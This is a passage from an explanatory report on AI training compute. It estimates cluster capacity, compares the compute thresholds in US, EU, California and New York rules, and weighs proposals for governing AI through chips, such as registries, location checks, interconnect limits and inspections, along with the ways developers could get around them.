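Colossus 2 reached about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in June 2026. With 4×10^14 useful operations per second from each, as in the earlier examples, 90 days of training would deliver:

1.1 million × 4×10^14 × 7.8 million seconds = 3.4×10^27 FLOP

That is about seven times the estimate for Grok 4 and still far below the utilization cliff. The result depends on how the developer trains. A 60-day run at 30% utilization would deliver half as much, while a 120-day run that reached 30% of the chips' 8-bit peak would deliver twice as much.

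Assuming that the whole site works on one training run causes a larger error, because the site's three known users also need chips for serving finished models and for the many smaller experiments that precede a large run.

Reinforcement learning makes the comparison even harder, because generating answers takes only 2 FLOP per parameter per token, compared with 6 for training, and chips spend more time waiting for data from memory while generating. A month of reinforcement learning therefore adds much less to a model's counted compute than a month of pre-training on the same chips.

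A forecast of training compute based on hardware can get even the direction of change wrong, as it would probably have done for OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. The company has not published the training compute of either model, but GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's computing capacity was growing quickly. This is probably because additional reinforcement learning on a smaller model improved performance more cheaply than another very large pre-training run would have.

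Pilz and colleagues found a tenfold gap between the largest company-owned supercomputers and the largest training runs. Dividing 3.4×10^27 FLOP by ten to correct roughly for this gap gives 3.4×10^26 FLOP, somewhat less than Grok 4's training used. A range from 3×10^26 to 3×10^27 FLOP is therefore more sensible than a single figure for a site of this size.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that, if trends continued, the largest run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. That much hardware could deliver 7.8×10^27 FLOP in 90 days. To predict the run's actual size, a forecaster would also need to know how the developer planned to divide its chips between training and other work. Epoch AI now estimates how much computing capacity each of five leading developers uses. These estimates help with sites that have several tenants, but they don't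 show how much of a developer's capacity goes into its largest run.

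## Laws that count compute: why large clusters can be governed, and the objections

Outsiders have to guess how much of a site's capacity goes into one training run, but a government can require the people who know to report it. The United States introduced such a requirement for large models and large clusters in October 2023 and dropped it 15 months later. The laws now in force in Europe and California, and the New York law that takes effect in January 2027, count only the operations used to train a model, wherever the chips are.

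### A cluster defined by its network

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, whose text appeared in the Federal Register (2023), required anyone who acquired, built or owned a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to tell the government where it was and how much computing power it had. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, a cluster had to meet three conditions:

- All its machines were in one data center.
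- A network of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them, directly or through other machines.
- Together they could in theory do 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

The network condition was presumably meant to exclude buildings whose chips could not work together on one training run. The threshold of 100 gigabits per second is reasonable, because training Llama 3 at that speed would have been slower but still practical. Meta's H100s had 400 gigabits per second each. At 100, the data-parallel exchange would have taken 1.5 seconds of each 6.2-second step, mostly while the chips were calculating, and the pipeline transfers another 0.7 seconds. However, the order doesn't specify whether the 100 gigabits apply to a chip, a server or a cable. On a server with eight GPUs, this can change the required bandwidth per chip by a factor of eight.

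It doesn't name a number format either. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, but only 50,500 in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast. The first 100,000 H100s at Colossus were therefore 1% short of the threshold in 16-bit and at nearly double the threshold in 8-bit. Meta's whole Llama 3 cluster, with about 24,600 GPUs, was below it in both formats.

Developers also had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. They had to describe current and planned training, how they protected it from attackers, who held the model's weights and how the model performed in safety tests. The cluster threshold and the 10^26 threshold are consistent, since a cluster that just met the definition would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days at 40% utilization.

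The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers training large models. For these rules, a run counted only if it used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the definition, so a run spread over several smaller data centers would not have counted.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. AGORA (a database of AI laws, not the training system of the same name) lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

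### The thresholds in Europe, California and New York

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Applies from | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who has duties | Any company offering the model in the EU | Developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million |
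| Main duties | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect against attacks | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report critical incidents | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports |
| Enforcement | Fines by the European Commission | Civil penalties of up to $1 million | A new state office and the Attorney General |

European law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company can contest this by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but it has to follow the rules while the Commission decides. The company cannot use its safety measures as an argument, because the Commission regards them as a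 way of managing a risk that still exists. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is just as capable.

The American states define a frontier model partly by compute, so a model trained with less than 10^26 operations falls outside the definition, however capable it is. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the California duties, which also include whistleblower protection, and BillTrack50, a bill-tracking service, gives the maximum penalty.

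New York originally planned to define large developers as those that spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). An amendment replaced this with California's revenue test. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use or build on other developers' models have no duties under the act, but even a small developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model. The law firm Davis Polk writes that the new state office will be part of New York's Department of Financial Services.

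Revenue is an odd test for a young industry, because a start-up with rich investors and few customers could train a model above 10^26 operations and still avoid the heavier duties. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that California also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which might include major investors, so the heavier duties may still apply to some start-ups.

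The next table shows the hardware needed to reach each threshold in 90 days at 40% utilization, with H100s using 16-bit arithmetic and Rubins using 8-bit. The cost is based on the rent DeepSeek assumed for each H800, $2 an hour.

| | 10^23 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 32 | 3,200 | 32,000 |
| Rubins | 2 | 184 | 1,840 |
| Cost on H100s | $140,000 | $14 million | $140 million |

Of the models described so far, only Grok 4 is known to exceed 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B are between the European and American thresholds. Two Chinese models, Pangu Ultra and LongCat-2.0, are almost exactly at the European threshold. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with 3.3×10^24 FLOP, a third of that threshold.

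### What goes into the count

The Commission's guidelines allow either of the two calculations introduced earlier: 6 × parameters × tokens for ordinary language models, or chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization. Their example of the second, hardware-based method is a model trained for 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip and 50% utilization, that comes to about 6.5×10^23 FLOP.

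Every operation counts equally toward the threshold, whatever its precision, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can reach it in half the time on the same chips.

Developers must generally count all the compute that contributes to the model's abilities. The European Commission's *Recital 111* lists pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The count includes compute used to generate data that the developer then throws away. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 100 answers of 10,000 tokens each, and the developer trains it on the best ten. Writing takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or 2×10^17 FLOP for all 100 answers. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 6×10^16 FLOP for the best ten. The total is 2.6×10^17 FLOP, but it would be only 8×10^16 if the developer counted just the ten selected answers.

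Developers may leave out of their compute count tests of the finished model, failed experiments that taught their engineers something, and intermediate results that the chips recalculate to save memory. They may also leave out the training of a larger "parent" model whose knowledge they transfer to a smaller one, which is called distillation. This last omission is substantial because a small model can get much of its ability from a parent trained with far more than 10^25 FLOP, while its own training compute stays well below the threshold.

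California's count similarly covers compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025).

The European rules apply unusually early. Companies allocate chips to a large run before it starts, so the Commission expects them to estimate the run's total compute at that point. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 operations, they have two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the estimate to two significant digits and explaining how they made it. A regulator can therefore learn of a model months before it exists. However, the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would ultimately decide what the law requires.

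### Why compute is easier to govern than algorithms

The best-known case for using chips to govern AI comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Their argument has four premises:

1. The most capable general-purpose models take far more compute to train than others.
2. To finish within months, a developer needs thousands of chips working together at once.
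3. A cluster of this size is expensive, uses a lot of power and is hard to hide.
4. Very few companies can make the chips, or the machines that produce them.

They conclude that governments can detect compute, measure it and keep it from people who break the rules. A chip can only be in one place, and whoever has it can cut off other users. Algorithms and data are much harder to control because anyone with a copy can make another. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to an encryption method called RSA.

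Sastry and colleagues argue that regulating only how people use finished models would not be enough, because running one copy of a model takes so little compute that nobody could find every user. Someone could also steal the weights. During training, however, a dangerous model is still in a few known buildings.

The evidence for the second and third premises has become stronger since 2024. Llama 3's cluster needed 27 MW, while Colossus 2 now has over 1,200 MW for computing equipment. Epoch AI tracks 99 sites using satellite images and public records. But Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that finding a data center doesn't reveal what is running inside it.

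The evidence cited for the fourth premise, that the supply chain is concentrated, is TSMC's roughly 90% share of the contract manufacturing of advanced chips in 2020, NVIDIA's share of over 90% in data-center GPUs, and ASML's position as the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC depends on. Controls can weaken this concentration by giving the countries they target a reason to build their own industry. China is doing so, but its output is still small enough that the premise holds for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips in 2026 to provide less than 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA's.

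### Better algorithms need less compute

The first premise is more vulnerable because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations, and each dollar buys more operations every year.

If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, it would fall tenfold in a little over three years. A model that once took 10^26 operations, or 90 days on 32,000 H100s, would then take 10^25 operations, which 184 Rubins could also do in 90 days. Those Rubins would fit in three racks, too few for a government to find from space.

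DeepSeek-V3 is an example of this problem. It rivalled the leading American models in DeepSeek's own tests, but it was trained with too little compute to be presumed to pose a systemic risk under the European law.

Sastry and colleagues reply that better algorithms also help the developers with the most chips. The compute needed to match GPT-4's abilities falls over time, but the compute needed to train the best model keeps rising as long as larger runs bring better results. New abilities should therefore appear first at a few companies that governments can watch.

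This is a good reply if the aim is early warning, because it gives governments time to find out what new models can do before many others have similar ones. It doesn't help keep a dangerous ability rare. Sastry and colleagues suggest using the compute that governments can control to build defences against models trained on compute they can't control, but that depends on defence being possible and on governments using the time well.

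Narrow models are harder to govern by counting compute. A model trained only on biological data might be dangerous with very little compute, which is why Biden's order set a lower threshold for such models, 10^23 operations. But a run of that size takes only 32 H100s, or four servers, for 90 days. A law can require developers to report it, but a regulator has little chance of discovering a run that they conceal. In AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledges a related weakness in the law, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

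### Compute after pre-training

Training compute was a better guide to a model's ability when developers improved models mainly by pre-training larger ones on more text. Developers have since put more effort into reinforcement learning and into letting models reason longer before answering. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

Reinforcement learning is a manageable problem for these laws, because both Europe and California include it in the count. But none of the thresholds includes compute used to answer questions, even though a model that writes many answers and selects the best can outperform a larger model that writes only one. Two companies could get quite different abilities from the same model, depending on how much compute they use to run it.

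A threshold for clusters avoids this difficulty because it applies whatever the chips are doing. Running a powerful model for millions of people, or running many thousands of copies of it on one hard problem, also takes a large data center. Biden's order would have required the data center's owner to report it, but the present European and state thresholds do not.

However, tracking clusters can identify only the largest users of compute. Sastry and colleagues expect compute governance to work less well for small deployments, especially of models whose weights anyone can download.

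### Training without one large site

The second premise is that the chips have to work together, and Biden's order added that they had to be in one data center. Training across several sites weakens both the premise and that requirement. Two linked sites with 60,000 H100s each would not count as a reportable cluster under the order, although their combined 16-bit performance would exceed its limit.

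Lawmakers can fix this by counting linked sites together. The European and state thresholds don't have this problem, because they count operations regardless of location.

Training over the internet is harder to regulate because many people own the chips. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant-72B run, for example. Under the Commission's guidelines, the coordinator is usually responsible for a model that a group develops together, though the group itself may be. This works for a company that organises a run, such as Pluralis Research, but it is less clear what a regulator could do about a network that nobody coordinates.

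These runs are too small for this to be a problem yet. Covenant-72B used 4.8×10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the European threshold and less than 1/200 of the American ones. Spreading a run out also doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, and usually increases it, because the methods that exchange less data are less efficient. A run of 10^26 FLOP still requires at least 32,000 H100s for 90 days, and those chips have to come from a seller.

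### Developers do their own counting

How well a threshold works depends on how accurately developers report their compute. The Commission asks for an estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. If a developer reports 1.1×10^25 FLOP, the figure estimated for Pangu Ultra, the true value could be between 0.8×10^25 and 1.4×10^25, so the model could be on either side of the threshold.

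The two permitted methods can also give different results. For Pangu Ultra MoE, the utilization Huawei reported is about twice what the 6-FLOP rule gives for 910B chips, so the hardware formula could yield about twice as much compute as counting parameters and tokens. Regulators can ask how a company made its estimate, since the guidelines require it to document its assumptions, but an outsider with satellite images could not resolve a twofold difference.

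Such errors don't change whether the largest models exceed the European threshold. Grok 4's estimated 5×10^26 FLOP is 50 times that threshold, and no reasonable method would put it below.

A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. In 2023, GPT-4 was one of the few models to have passed 10^25 FLOP, but by 2026 a run of that size needed only a few racks of the newest chips. The European criterion for a general-purpose model is lower, at 10^23 FLOP. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above it by July 2025, and another 126 that might be.

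The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law, and the European Commission's *Article 51* names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The text in force on 27 July 2026 still had the original number. It is not obvious whether the Commission should raise or lower it. The threshold has to rise as training runs grow if it is meant to cover only the most advanced models, but it has to fall as algorithms improve if it is meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability. One number cannot do both for long, so a law that relies on compute also needs a direct test of ability. The European law allows for this through its power to designate models, while California and New York would have to change their definitions.

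### Registering chips and checking where they are

Reporting rules depend on people obeying them. Several proposals would let governments check compliance using records of the chips or the network that connects them.

Registering clusters above a set size is the most developed idea, because Biden's order already required it. Sastry and colleagues also propose an international registry of chips. Each chip would have a unique identifier, and manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. Building a secret factory for unregistered chips would be extremely difficult, but when they wrote, it was still an open question how to attach an identifier cheaply without damaging the chip or letting someone alter the identifier.

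The registry would have to be very complete. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold computing capacity equal to 20.2 million H100s. The 32,000 needed for a run of 10^26 operations are about 0.16% of that total. If 1% of all chips were missing from the registry, they would be enough for six such runs, although they would be useful for training only if one group obtained many of them.

Location checks could help find chips that have gone missing. One method times a chip's reply to a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it with a digital signature that only that chip can produce. Light takes 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, so a reply within 2 milliseconds means the chip is at most 200 km away. Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it cannot seem closer unless someone has copied its key. Such a check could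 confirm that a chip is still in the country where its buyer said it would be, but it would not show what the chip is being used for.

### Limiting the links between chips

A more drastic proposal is to build the limit into the hardware. Chips would communicate at full speed within an approved group but only very slowly with chips outside it. Buyers could then use fast chips for ordinary work but could not join thousands of them into a cluster. The US government asked the public for technical ideas of this kind when it revised its export rules. Sastry and colleagues describe the approach as "highly speculative", and in 2024 it was still only a proposal.

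The Llama 3 run shows roughly how tight the limit would have to be. Each replica of the model used 128 GPUs, and each GPU received 19 GB from the other replicas per step. If each replica were an approved group, and each chip could exchange only 0.1 GB a second with chips outside its group (1/500 of the normal speed), receiving the 19 GB would take 190 seconds. Each step would then take about 30 times as long, which would make training a large model impractical.

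But a method like DiLoCo needs to make this exchange only once every 500 updates, so the same 190 seconds would add about 6% to the training time. The 128 replicas would learn less efficiently because they rarely exchange results. If Epoch AI's extrapolation is right, they would need about two and a half times as much compute. So a developer with enough compute could still train a model under a limit that looks prohibitive for ordinary training.

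The size of the approved group matters just as much. If regulators allowed full speed within a rack, one rack of 72 Rubins could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in 76 days at 40% utilization, or in about six months at the 17% that DeepSeek achieved. Regulators would have to reconsider the group's size with every generation of chips, but the chips they had already approved would stay in use.

### Checking what a cluster is doing

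Cloud companies bill customers by the hour for each chip, so they already have a record of chip use. This record can rule out a large training run without revealing anything about the customer's work. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days can do at most 7.7×10^24 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, even at 100% utilization, so they cannot have reached 10^25. But if the customer rents 30,000, the bill doesn't show whether they were training a model or serving one.

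Network traffic might show whether a cluster is training a model or serving one. Sastry and colleagues point out that a cluster serving a model constantly exchanges data with its users over the internet, while a training cluster mostly reads from local storage. The chips in a training cluster also exchange gradients with each other at regular intervals. An inspector could look for these patterns without seeing the data itself.

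Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. Most of its compute goes into generating answers, which looks much like serving a model to users and can happen far from the chips that update the weights. A check designed to recognise pre-training traffic could therefore miss a growing part of training.

Under another proposal, chips would keep signed records of their work, which the developer could later show to an inspector. The developer might also save checkpoints during training so that the inspector could repeat a few randomly chosen steps and compare the results. The developer would not have to hand over everything, but the comparison would not be simple, because changing how a calculation is divided among chips slightly changes the rounding. The inspector would need a similar machine or would have to allow for small differences. Sastry and colleagues present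 these methods as research directions and do not claim they are ready for use.

Two other ideas are chips that would stop or slow down unless a regulator regularly renewed their licence, and large runs that could start only after several parties had approved them. Nuclear weapons have comparable locks. Both ideas were still only proposals in 2024, and both would create serious new risks. An attacker who gained control of the licensing system could shut down data centers around the world. In synchronous training, a single chip whose licence expired by mistake would stop all the others.

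### Who watches the computers

Proposals that give governments more information also create a security risk. A regulator's files would show which companies were training the largest models, when, and with how many chips, and competitors and foreign intelligence services would want to steal them. Sastry and colleagues warn that a leak could speed up the race that the rules were supposed to slow down.

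Control over compute also gives a government political power, which it could use to deny chips to critics as well as to reckless developers. Large companies may also persuade it to write rules that keep out smaller rivals. Sastry and colleagues therefore recommend exempting small-scale and non-AI computing, protecting privacy by technical means, and using controls on compute only where acting after the harm would be too late. They disagree among themselves about which of their proposals, if any, would be worth adopting.

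They also recommend regular reviews of what the rules cover. Biden's order shows why, because it defined a cluster using a threshold of 10^20 operations per second. In 2023, reaching that threshold took at least 50,500 H100 chips in more than 6,300 servers. With Rubins, it takes about 5,700 chips in 80 racks, and Colossus 2 has about 29 times the threshold capacity. If the order had stayed in force unchanged, a rule written for a few giant machines would now apply to many ordinary data centers.
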